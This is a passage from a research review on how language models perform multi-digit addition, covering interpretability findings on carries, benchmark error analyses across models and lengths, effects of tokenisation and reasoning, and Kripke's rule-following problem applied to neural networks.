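Those tests used sums with no carries. The team then swapped in the ones column from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 should produce a carry. The most favoured new answer was 572, which changed the ones digit but not the tens digit. The answer with the carry, 582, gained much less. The digit groups therefore don't seem to pass carries to each other, and the researchers conclude that the carry is probably handled somewhere else. The study locates the digit sums but doesn't explain the carry, which is the difficult part of long addition.

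Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, describes a sequence of stages across the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Probes first detect the form of the problem, then the carries and the sum, and finally the separate digits of the answer. The correct token becomes the model's top choice only between layers 23 and 31. The carry and sum probes both approach 100% accuracy at around layer 19, so they give no evidence that the model works out the carries first and uses them to get the sum. The order of the later stages is also uncertain, because one sum probe could distinguish the totals 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit, by layer 19, while a separate probe for single digits became reliable only at around layer 28. Yan read the model's internal vectors but did not intervene on them to test which stages the answer depends on.

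### Work from 2026

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied longer sums than the others. They had Qwen3-4B add three 10-digit numbers, writing the answer one digit at a time from the left, and examined the final layer's vectors at every digit. The vectors formed ten groups, one for each digit the model was about to write, and within each group they were sorted by the incoming carry. When the model wrote a wrong digit, the vector tended to lie between groups and the digit tended to be off by one.

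Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity. If r_1, r_2, r_3 and so on are the digit sums of the columns to the right, the quantity is

- Φ = r_1/10 + r_2/100 + r_3/1000 + …

The true carry is Φ rounded down. On this account, the model has only a noisy estimate of Φ, so it makes mistakes when Φ is close to a whole number. For 147 + 293, Φ = 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40, and a small error doesn't change the carry. For 147 + 255, Φ = 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, and a slight underestimate can give a carry of 0 instead of 1. For 256 + 142, Φ = 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98, and a slight overestimate can give a carry of 1 instead of 0.

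This would explain why Mistral and Gemma did better than chance on the ambiguous sums but far from perfectly, since the ones column contributes to the estimate with only a tenth of the weight of the tens. But this explanation is an inference across different models, and Wen's own evidence comes largely from the last layer, where vectors would probably be sorted by the next digit however the model had computed it.

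*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that in models that are good at arithmetic, attention moves information between tokens and the MLPs combine it, while weaker models show no such division of work. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding by Feucht and colleagues that a language model uses the same mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model turns the months into numbers and adds them. This is evidence against the view that models learn a separate set of tricks for every kind of question, but it doesn't show that they use the same mechanism for numbers of different lengths.

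### Where the accounts conflict

| Account | Models | Problems | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues, heuristics | Llama-3-8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Numbers and answers of one token | Patching and ablating neurons |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark, rotations | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Numbers from 0 to 99 | Patching in fitted vectors |
| Baeumel and colleagues, digit pathways | Llama-3-8B and 70B, OLMo-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B | Three-digit sums, mostly without carries | Swapping groups of neurons |
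| Yan, stages | Mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mostly three-digit sums | Probes |
| Wen and colleagues, noisy carry | Qwen3-4B | Three 10-digit numbers | Probes and maps of the last layer |

Some of the conflict comes from describing the same thing at different levels. A neuron that is active for even results looks like a heuristic when studied alone, but it would also be expected if the model places numbers on a circle with period 2. Similarly, a neuron for results from 900 to 999 could belong to a pathway for the hundreds digit. *Modular Arithmetic* examined a small sample of neurons and found some that fit this pattern, including an even-number neuron in the ones group and a 900-to-999 neuron in the hundreds group. The paper suggests that heuristics may be fragments of digit pathways.

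Rotations could also explain the missing carry in the swapping experiment. If the ones digit comes from the circle of 10 and the tens digit from the circle of 100, changing only the circle of 10 would turn 578 into 572 without changing the tens digit. None of these studies tested this explanation.

Researchers still disagree about how systematic the method is. If GPT-J adds by rotation, the same operation should work for every pair of numbers it can place on the circles, whereas a collection of separate rules could miss sums anywhere in the range. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's test, GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 right. Either an imprecise rotation or an incomplete set of rules could produce that score. Both teams intervened on sums the model answers correctly, and such interventions are poorly suited to deciding between these explanations.

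Tokenisation explains other differences. A model that writes 578 as one token needs pathways for all three digits. Gemma-2-9B writes one digit at a time, and *Modular Arithmetic* reports finding a large group of neurons for the hundreds, a group for the tens that shrank after a few layers, and none for the ones. A model that looks one digit ahead would need these groups. Nikankin and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for models that split numbers into single digits.

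### From three digits to thirty

Most of these analyses cover one pass through the network, which produces a single token. When that token is the whole answer, there is no next column, so the experiment can't show whether the model would apply the same step again. Even within one token, the model's method may change with the number of digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a sharp break at 100 in how GPT-J represents numbers, which they take as a sign that the model treats three-digit numbers differently.

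The small networks do write long answers, but Quirke, Neo and Barez found that the details of how they add change with the number of digits. The final value of a carry appeared two tokens later than the algorithm would allow in networks for 5 or 6 digits, and three tokens later in 8-digit ones. At 10 to 13 digits, the probes could barely separate the carry from other information. A circuit found in a three-digit network is therefore weak evidence about thirty-digit addition. A better test would follow the same heads as the numbers grow past the trained range, as Cho and colleagues did for one extra digit in their model with shared labels.

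If Wen's account is right, a model needs ten times the precision for each extra column a carry passes through, because a carry through k columns leaves Φ within about 10^(−k) of a whole number. To write the first digit of 99,999,999 + 1, it would have to distinguish a Φ of 1 from the 0.99999999 it would get if the second number were 0.

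## General-purpose language models on long sums

Most studies of the internal workings of pretrained models use short sums. Other researchers have given deployed models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sums with tens or hundreds of digits and marked only the answers. A low score at 60 digits shows that a model is unreliable at that length, but it does not strictly show a failure of length generalisation, because the lengths of the sums in the model's training data are unknown. Tokenisation also complicates the results, since many deployed models read and write numbers in chunks of up to three digits.

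A model can also reach its answer in different ways. It can write the total straight away. It can reason in writing first, which lets it break the sum into small steps, though the developer often hides this working from the user. If it has a code tool, it can write a one-line program, and an ordinary computer then does the addition. A score is hard to interpret without knowing which method the model used.

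The studies below tested models from 2024 and 2025, all of which now have successors.

### A hundred sums at every length

The most systematic test comes from Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google, in *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026). They drew 100 random pairs of numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits, for 10,000 sums in all. They asked each model for A + B and told it to write just the answer. They tried several other wordings, but none gave much better results.

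The marking was lenient. The researchers removed commas and accepted a response if any number in it was exactly right, so a response that gave the correct total and then a different one was still marked correct.

Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B were tested without a code tool, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was also tested with one. Without the tool, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

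Long carry chains can't be the main cause of the failures. These were ordinary sums, and only about 4% of random 100-digit sums contain a carry that passes through three or more columns.

Models sometimes added longer numbers more accurately than shorter ones. With 100 sums per length, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so most small rises and falls are probably due to chance. One regular pattern, described below, was too large to be chance.

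The prompt asked for only the answer, but some of these models can reason in hidden text before they reply, and the paper does not give their reasoning settings. The scores therefore measure performance when a user asks for only the answer, not necessarily performance without intermediate working.

### Shifted numbers and close carries

Bie and colleagues found that most wrong answers were of two kinds. One is misalignment, in which the model adds digits from different columns. The correct answer to 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011. If the model shifts the first number one place to the left, the sum becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. The researchers classed an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of the total for some shift of 1 to 10 places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time. They didn't require a longer match because models tend to make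 further mistakes after the first.

The other kind involves a close carry, which is a column whose total, including any incoming carry, is either 9, just too small to produce a carry, or 10, just large enough. In 11 + 19 = 30, the ones column adds to 10, and a model that misses the carry starts its answer with 2. In 10 + 19 = 29, the ones column adds to 9, and a model that carries by mistake starts its answer with 3.

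To find these errors, the researchers read each wrong answer from the left and stopped at the first wrong digit. They counted a close-carry error if that digit was one too high and the next column's total was 9, or one too low and the next column's total was 10. A wrong digit chosen at random would fit this description about 2% of the time.

| Model | Digits per token | Share of errors that are misalignments or close carries |
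|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to 3 | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | Up to 3 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | Up to 3 | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. These are shares of each model's errors, so they don't show which model was more accurate. Some models also produced runaway answers at least 50% longer than the correct one, and occasionally thousands of digits long.

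A missed close carry usually makes only a digit or two of the answer wrong, whereas a misalignment can make nearly every digit wrong. These errors match the distinction that Zhou, Alon and colleagues drew in their small models between finding the digits that belong together and adding them with the carry. Large pretrained models have trouble with both steps.

Close carries are much more common than long carry chains, since about a fifth of the columns in a random sum total 9 or 10. The errors at these columns fit Wen, Zhu and colleagues' account of Qwen3-4B, in which the model makes a noisy estimate of a continuous quantity Φ and rounds it down to get the carry. Φ is between 0.9 and 1 when a column totals 9, and between 1 and 1.1 when it totals 10, so these are the columns where a small error in Φ can change the carry from 0 to 1 or the reverse. The one-digit lookahead rule of Baeumel and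 colleagues would be uncertain at only about half of them, the ones where the two digits themselves add to 9. But nobody has examined the internals of the closed models in the Google test to check either explanation.

### Numbers in groups of three

GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, especially for longer numbers. Bie and colleagues link this to its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. It cuts a string of digits into groups of three from the left and puts any remaining one or two digits in a final token. So 123456 becomes 123 and 456, while 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. The token 456 stands for 456 in the first number but 4,560 in the second, because a token's value depends on how many digits follow it. The groups match the usual thousands and millions only when the length is a multiple of three.

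The researchers found the same three-digit pattern in the misalignment errors of GPT-4o, which also uses three-digit tokens, and Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Opus 4.1 probably splits numbers in a similar way, because Anthropic's token counter showed one extra token for every three digits. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to give each digit its own token, did not show the pattern. The most common misalignment was also consistent with these token sizes, at three digits for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 and one digit for the Gemini and Gemma models.

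This evidence is a correlation between tokenisers and errors across a few models that differ in many other ways. An earlier experiment also supports the link. As Bie and colleagues note, Singh and Strouse found in 2024 that GPT-4 added more accurately when separators forced it to group digits from the right.

The models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so one digit per token is not necessarily best. A 100-digit number takes 100 single-digit tokens but only 34 tokens of up to three digits each, which leaves fewer items to line up. The researchers suggest that three-digit tokens may help, but that the shorter token at the end removes part of the benefit.

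### What a constant error rate predicts

Suppose a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and makes no other mistakes. It then gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − p)^n. A random sum of about 75 digits has 15 close carries. If p is 2%, the model gets 0.98^15, or about 74%, of such sums right.

The same formula gives the length at which accuracy falls to a chosen level s. Set (1 − p)^n = s and take logarithms of both sides:

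- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(s)
- n = ln(s) / ln(1 − p)

Sinha and colleagues call this length the horizon and write it in terms of the success rate per step, here 1 − p. With p = 2% and s = 50%, the horizon is about 34 close carries, or roughly 170 digits. The table applies the formula to random sums, counting one close carry per five digits.

| Error rate per close carry | 10 digits | 50 digits | 100 digits | Close carries at which accuracy reaches 50% |
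|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 60% | 36% | 14 |
| 2% | 96% | 82% | 67% | 34 |
| 1% | 98% | 90% | 82% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 99% | 98% | 693 |

For a small error rate p per step, the 50% horizon, the number of steps at which a model has a 50% chance of having made no errors, is about 0.69/p. A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step therefore has a horizon ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that short tests understate progress, since an improvement in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% hardly shows on a 10-digit sum.

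A score that declines smoothly with length can come from a correct procedure carried out unreliably or from a wrong rule. For example, a model that ignores carries passing through three or more columns also fails at a roughly constant rate per column, because such carries turn up at random. A researcher could distinguish the two by giving the model the same sums several times, since random slips would fall on different sums each time, while a wrong rule would keep failing on the same ones.

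Bie and colleagues tested the formula on sums with 15 close carries. For each model they chose the p that matched its overall accuracy, leaving out answers with other kinds of error. They then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. If errors are independent, the chance of getting exactly i right before the first mistake is p(1 − p)^i. The counts often followed this pattern closely, most of all for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely to make a mistake at the last close carry, which has the fewest columns to its right that could affect it.

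By contrast, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, rejected the hypothesis that errors are independent in all 19 combinations of model and task they tested. (This is not the Hou of the Turing Programs paper.) They gave models addition problems in batches of ten, without tools, and usually posed 100 problems at each length. They also tested two other repetitive tasks, one of which was to replace each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. In every combination, accuracy stayed high for short problems and then dropped faster than a constant error rate allows.

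For addition, accuracy fell to 50% at these lengths:

- 73 digits for Grok 4
- 79 digits for Gemini 2.5 Flash
- 244 digits for Claude 4 Sonnet
- 344 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro

If Gemini 2.5 Pro had made errors at a constant rate per digit, a score of 50% at 344 digits would imply 84% at a quarter of that length. Its accuracy instead fell more slowly at first and more steeply later, which shows that the error rate per digit rises with length. The data do not determine the exact law, because several different formulas for a sudden drop fitted them about equally well.

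Carries are unlikely to be the whole cause. In the letter task, each letter can be replaced without looking at any other, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on strings from a 26-letter alphabet fell to 50% at only 19 letters. Its training may have included much more addition than letter shifting.

Hou and colleagues also found that splitting a long problem into parts helped on their third task, which combines two strings of symbols position by position. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 50% point rose from about 80 positions to 136 when the model handled the problem in two parts, and to 155 with three. If the error rate were constant, splitting would make no difference, because the total number of steps stays the same. Hou and colleagues did not try splitting with addition.

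The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Bie and colleagues looked at one kind of error in sums of similar difficulty, whereas Hou and colleagues compared whole answers across lengths. Both results would follow if p is roughly constant within a sum but higher in longer sums. Hidden reasoning could also cause a sudden drop in accuracy, for example if a model works out every column up to some length and skips steps beyond it. Hou and colleagues disabled tools but not hidden reasoning, so their scores do not measure how well models add without it.

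### Running sums

A long sum can also consist of many small numbers. In the running-sum test of Sinha and colleagues, each word the model receives stands for a number between −99 and 99, which it must add to the total. Because positive and negative values partly cancel, the total almost always has at most four digits, even after 2,000 additions. The test therefore involves many operands but almost no long carries.

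Without written reasoning, even the best model in that trial, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to exceed 4.5% per turn to produce that drop, but the actual rate rose over successive turns.

Earlier mistakes were part of the cause, but a longer text might also make the task harder whatever it contains. To separate the two effects, the researchers controlled how many of the earlier answers were wrong. They marked a turn correct if the model added the new value correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

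Both causes lowered accuracy in the smaller models. Even when all the earlier answers were right, these models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but their accuracy, too, fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that these models continue the pattern in the text, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

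The Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing did not show this effect even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Models that answered directly did better when shown only the most recent turns. Asking models to check their previous total first gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up the context window and introduced new errors.

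In a separate test, the models received the whole list of words at once. The researchers searched for the longest list that each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which are very large models, couldn't manage more than six words. The results with reasoning, from September 2025, were much better:

| Model with written reasoning | Longest list |
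|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

At a constant error rate, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues point out that a network could in principle add many numbers in a list in parallel instead of in order. They therefore also asked models to multiply chains of small matrices, which is thought to be harder to do in parallel. The models could not multiply even two matrices without reasoning, but they handled much longer chains with it.

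### The same models with and without reasoning

In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (2026), Kreitner, Hager and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of bare answers with written reasoning. They gave models the same 500 additions and subtractions with reasoning at its maximum setting and with it off or nearly off. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and included negative numbers and decimals, so models often had to line up decimal points. The table shows exact-match accuracy and the average number of tokens the model wrote per problem.

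| Model, all from 2025 | Little or no reasoning | Tokens | Maximum reasoning | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 21 | 98.4% | 3,779 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% | 13 | 92.4% | 5,515 |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 22 | 92.0% | 3,899 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 108 | 91.0% | 4,761 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2% | 22 | 84.0% | 3,084 |

Reasoning improved every model, but the models wrote thousands of tokens to add two 15-digit numbers, which takes about 15 short steps by column addition. The extra text did not always remove the worst errors. With maximum reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro got more answers exactly right, but when it was wrong, it tended to go wrong nearer the start of the number.

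The difference was greater for multiplication, where reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy from 14.2% to 97.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved only from 13.6% to 27.8% with reasoning, although it generated nearly 14,000 tokens per problem.

Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators or code, but could not check whether the closed models used them anyway, so they treat those models' scores as upper limits.

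Some researchers regard both long reasoning and tools as crutches and propose changing how models represent numbers. Their scheme encodes each number as a single token that contains its bits in a standard 64-bit floating-point format. Small language models trained with this scheme learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. However, the format holds only about 15 to 17 significant digits, so the scheme does not solve the problem of longer numbers.

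In the Google test, a code tool made much more difference than model size. Gemini 2.5 Pro usually wrote a short Python program and was the only system to avoid a large drop in accuracy by 100 digits. It still made some errors, either because it didn't use the tool or copied the program's answer wrongly. A high score with a tool shows that a model can recognise a sum and pass it to the tool correctly, but not whether the network itself can add.

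### Unreliable execution or no reliable method

Sinha and colleagues argue that people mistake execution errors for an inability to reason. Their prompt supplied the plan and the values, and the models did single steps almost perfectly, so the later failures must come from carrying out the steps. Bie and colleagues saw similar failures but conclude that the models have not learned a reliable way to add and rely on error-prone strategies instead.

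The Google researchers' conclusion seems better supported for bare answers to long sums. Someone who adds column by column finds a column total of 9 or 10 no harder than any other, because 5 + 4 is as easy as 5 + 3. A model whose errors cluster at those totals is probably estimating the carry in some way. The school method also works equally well for 30 digits and 31, whereas GPT-5's accuracy depended on whether the length was a multiple of three. Errors like these suggest a procedure that differs from the column rule, even if it usually gives the same answers.

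The case for execution failure is stronger in the running-sum test, where the model writes down each total and only has to add a small number to it. Even there, the effect of earlier mistakes is hard to explain as execution failure. If the model simply added each new value to the latest total, older mistakes would not affect the next addition, but in models without written reasoning they did.

GPT-5 failed nearly a quarter of problems with at most 15 digits when it answered directly, but fewer than one in 50 when it reasoned in writing first. To answer directly, the network must determine every carry within a fixed number of layers, while written reasoning lets the same network take one small step at a time. It could have a poor method for answering directly and a good one for written reasoning, in which case both readings would be right about different uses of the model.

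### Other symbols, another base and the other order

Besides changing the length, one can test whether a model has learned a general rule by changing the digit symbols, the order of the two numbers or the base. The column rule works with any symbols and in either order, and needs only a small change for a different base. If a model does well only on familiar sums, its method may depend on the form those sums took in training.

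In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) replaced the digits and signs in sums with other symbols. Each prompt gave a table of the new symbols and then a sum of two numbers with three to five digits. In one case, "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4 and so on, so that 34,825 + 6,071 read as a request to name the capital of France in one word. The correct answer was 40,896, in digits or in the new symbols, but some responses were "Paris".

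The team used five sums with five kinds of symbol and repeated each prompt ten times. The table gives the percentage of the 50 answers that were correct.

| What the symbols look like | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Unrelated words | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| A statement | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| A request for a longer text | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
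| A question with a one-word answer | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

In the table, o1 made only three mistakes in 250 attempts, which doesn't support De Leeuw and colleagues' general conclusion that language models have no genuine capacity to reason. GPT-4o and r1 also have identical figures in four of the five rows, an unlikely coincidence that is a reason to treat those figures with caution.

Unfamiliar symbols did little harm by themselves, as every model scored at least 94% with meaningless letters. Scores fell when the symbols had a misleading meaning. A model can translate the symbols into ordinary digits, add those, and translate back if necessary, so a high score shows that it can use the table but not whether its method for adding would work directly on new symbols.

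A model cannot avoid a new base as easily in this way, although it can still convert to base 10 and back. In base 7 the digits run from 0 to 6, and a column produces a carry when its total reaches 7. In the base-7 sum 45 + 36, the right column is 5 + 6, or eleven, which gives 4 and a carry of 1. The next column is 4 + 3 + 1, or eight, which gives 1 and a carry of 1, so the answer is 114. The procedure is the same as in base 10, but some single-digit sums are written differently.

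*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested eight older open models from the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families in both bases. All the models reasoned in writing, and the base-7 prompts stated the carry rule. For each number of digits from 1 to 10, every model had 32 attempts at each of 50 additions and 50 multiplications in each base.

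Repeating the same sums can separate random slips from a wrong rule. In base 10, every model solved every addition at least once. However, the numbers were short, and 50 random sums per length contain few long carries.

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, got only 8% of 3-digit additions in base 7 right on its first attempt, but solved 98% of them at least once in 32 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, 32 attempts would solve about 93%. The model could produce almost all of these answers, but very unreliably, and a user without the correct answers could not tell which attempt to trust.

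Multiplication in base 7 was much harder. Averaged over the eight models and ten lengths, 40% of the problems remained unsolved after 32 attempts. The smallest model solved none with seven or more digits. The 7-billion-parameter model failed on 6% of 3-digit problems and 74% of 4-digit ones. Some of these failures may be due to the limit of 10,240 tokens per attempt, since the models used an average of 7,391 tokens on base-7 multiplication, compared with 2,702 on base-10 addition. Liu and colleagues caution that a model may still be able to solve a problem it failed in all 32 attempts.

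Swapping the two numbers is an even simpler change, since it leaves the digits, the columns and the answer the same. Yan describes earlier tests in which models that were good at ordinary addition did badly with unfamiliar symbols, or treated A + B differently from B + A, and takes this as a sign that they rely on surface patterns. The swapped sums support that inference only if swapping the numbers produces more disagreements than asking the same sum twice, because a model that makes random errors will sometimes give different answers to the same sum.

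## Whether finite tests can show that a rule was learned

Any test contains a finite number of sums, but the column rule covers infinitely many. Mohsenvand constructed models that pass every test up to a chosen length and fail on longer runs, so a perfect score can't by itself show what a network will do at the next length. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more radical problem about people, using addition as his main example.

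### Plus and quus

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out the case. Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

All of Jones's past answers fit quus as well as they fit plus. The sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, but asks what made her word "plus" mean addition rather than quus before she answered. She might reply that she learned a general method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, combining them and counting the result. But by "count" she may have meant "quount", which agrees with counting in every case she has met. The sceptic can raise the same doubt about any further instruction she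 cites.

Kripke's sceptical challenge differs from ordinary doubt about induction. A researcher who has tested a network on sums of up to 40 digits may doubt what it will do with 41, but the network will do something definite, and running it will settle the matter. Kripke's sceptic allows Jones a perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour, and argues that none of these facts determines that she means plus. The sceptic concludes that if someone in that position can't find such a fact, it doesn't exist. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) treats the challenge as different in kind from scepticism about knowledge, though it notes that Hannah Ginsborg disagrees. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything by any word "insane and intolerable" and looked for a way to avoid it.

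### Replies to the sceptic

The most discussed reply is that Jones means plus because she is disposed to give the sum, meaning that she would give it if asked. But some numbers are too long for her to read in a lifetime, so her dispositions also fit a function that agrees with plus for every pair she could ever add and gives 5 for the rest. Simon Blackburn answers that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though nobody could get it there before it decayed. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be the same glass there, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers, and we can't learn her actual dispositions from what she would do with such a brain.

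Dispositions also include mistakes. Suppose that Smith always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means, he means a function without carrying, and 28 is correct. Jelassi and colleagues trained some encoders to add and others to drop carries, so 28 would be an error from the first group but correct from the second. Jared Warren proposes counting only what people reliably answer in normal conditions, such as when they are sober and rested. Critics reply that a sober and rested person might still mean some other function and make regular mistakes. Kripke's most general objection is that a disposition describes what Jones will answer, while what she means by "plus" determines what she should answer.

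Another reply is that plus is simpler than quus. David Lewis argued that adding is a more natural thing to intend, because quadding is "worse by a disjunction". Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. A second objection is that Jones knows what she means without comparing hypotheses about her past answers. This objection doesn't apply to networks, because researchers have to infer a network's procedure from evidence. But they need a measure of simplicity that matches what training favours, and the obvious measures can mislead. In the parity experiments of Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, the networks behaved like a program with 31 rules, although a program with 7 would have worked at every length.

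Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, discuss a version of this reply that concerns inductive bias, which is anything in a network's design or training that favours one way of extending the examples over another. They accept that a designer can build in a bias towards the correct rule, but object that this doesn't give the model a general ability to follow rules or learn new ones. That is a fair objection to claims about general ability, but a bias that reliably leads to addition is still a good reason to expect that a particular network will go on adding correctly.

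Kripke's answer, on Wittgenstein's behalf, is shared practice. We say that Jones means plus when her answers agree with ours often enough and her mistakes look like slips in following our procedure. Wright (1984) points out that a community's past answers are finite too, so they can't establish an objective fact about meaning any more than a lone speaker's can. Barman and colleagues add that other people continually correct a speaker, while a model under test is only compared with a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgments. That contrast is weak for addition, because anyone with a computer can generate and mark new sums indefinitely.

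### What changes for a network

If a network always outputs the most probable token, its weights determine its output for every input it can accept. Whether it gives 125 or 5 for 68 + 57 is therefore settled before anyone runs it. Inspecting the weights can reveal errors that nobody has yet observed. Quirke and Barez, for example, used their analysis of a one-layer adder to predict which sums it would get wrong.

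A network is still finite, because it can read only a limited amount of text and rounds its numbers to a fixed number of bits. A complete list of its inputs and outputs would therefore fit plus, but also many functions that differ from plus on longer numbers. But Blackburn's reply works better for some networks than it does for Jones. The adder that Shaw and colleagues compiled with ALTA handles longer numbers by applying the same layer more times, so one can say what it would do with a million-digit sum using the same weights. A model that learned a separate vector for each position has no vectors for positions beyond its maximum, so nothing about the model determines what it would do there.

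It is harder to say what makes an output a mistake. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reports a 1984 lecture in which Kripke argued that a physical device malfunctions only relative to a program. His example was "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers below some enormous limit and zero above it. A machine's physical make-up doesn't determine whether it is a multiplier that will eventually break down or a nultiplier that is working correctly. For a calculator, the designers' intentions determine which it is. The designers of a neural network choose the task and the training data, but they don't write the procedure it learns. When Quirke and Barez's adder fails on a long carry chain, it gets the designers' task wrong because it is following its own two-column rule exactly.

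Burgess also reports that Kripke explained in the lecture why a machine with bounded memory can add but can't multiply. If the digits arrive one column at a time, an adder has to store only the carry. Finite tests can therefore establish correctness at every length if a proof shows that every longer problem breaks down into cases the tests have covered. Mohsenvand's proof did this for a small model that had learned a table. Kripke's sceptic could still ask what the symbols in the proof mean, but that doubt would apply to every mathematical proof.

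### Fine-tuned models just beyond their trained range

No such guarantee exists for an ordinary language model that reads and writes whole numbers. Barman and colleagues compare its training data to Jones's past sums, and conclude that passing a finite test, even one with longer numbers, doesn't show that a model has learned the rule. They also expect that models trained on a finite set of examples generally won't have learned it.

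To illustrate this, they fine-tuned pretrained models on 50,000 sums each and tested them on numbers up to four digits longer than any in the fine-tuning data. They modified some models to help them add. A "column decoder" represents the operands digit by digit in aligned columns and produces the answer lowest digit first. "Number vectors" add an encoding of the whole number to the vectors of its tokens, with extra training on features such as carries. The Abacus version uses the shared labels of McLeish and colleagues. The table shows exact match, averaged over three runs.

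| Model | Longest trained number | Help | In trained range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | None | 30.18% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | Column decoder | 99.50% | 58.34% | 1.36% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | None | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Number vectors | 97.69% | 26.65% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | None | 76.12% | 0% | 0% |
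| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Number vectors | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Abacus positions | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | None | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Number vectors | 99.11% | 33.55% | 8.18% |

A constant error rate per digit can't explain these drops, because it would have kept the Abacus model above 80% at 23 to 24 digits. Barman and colleagues count the model's 34.20% accuracy as a positive result because the labels greatly extend the range even though they contain no carrying procedure.

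However, that 34.20% understates what models can achieve with such labels. McLeish and colleagues' models, trained from scratch on 400 times as many sums of up to 20 digits, averaged more than 90% on longer sums of up to 100 digits. The drop just past 20 digits is therefore better evidence about this way of fine-tuning a small model than about transformers in general.

Barman and colleagues also used linear probes to look for the last digit of the sum inside Llama-3.2-1B, on problems with operands from 0 to 999. After plain fine-tuning, the probe identified the digit 12.7% of the time, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. After training with number vectors, it did so 84.8% of the time. Yet the model trained with number vectors got only 0.10% of sums right at 18 to 19 digits. They infer that having the right numerical information inside a model isn't enough for stable length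 generalisation.

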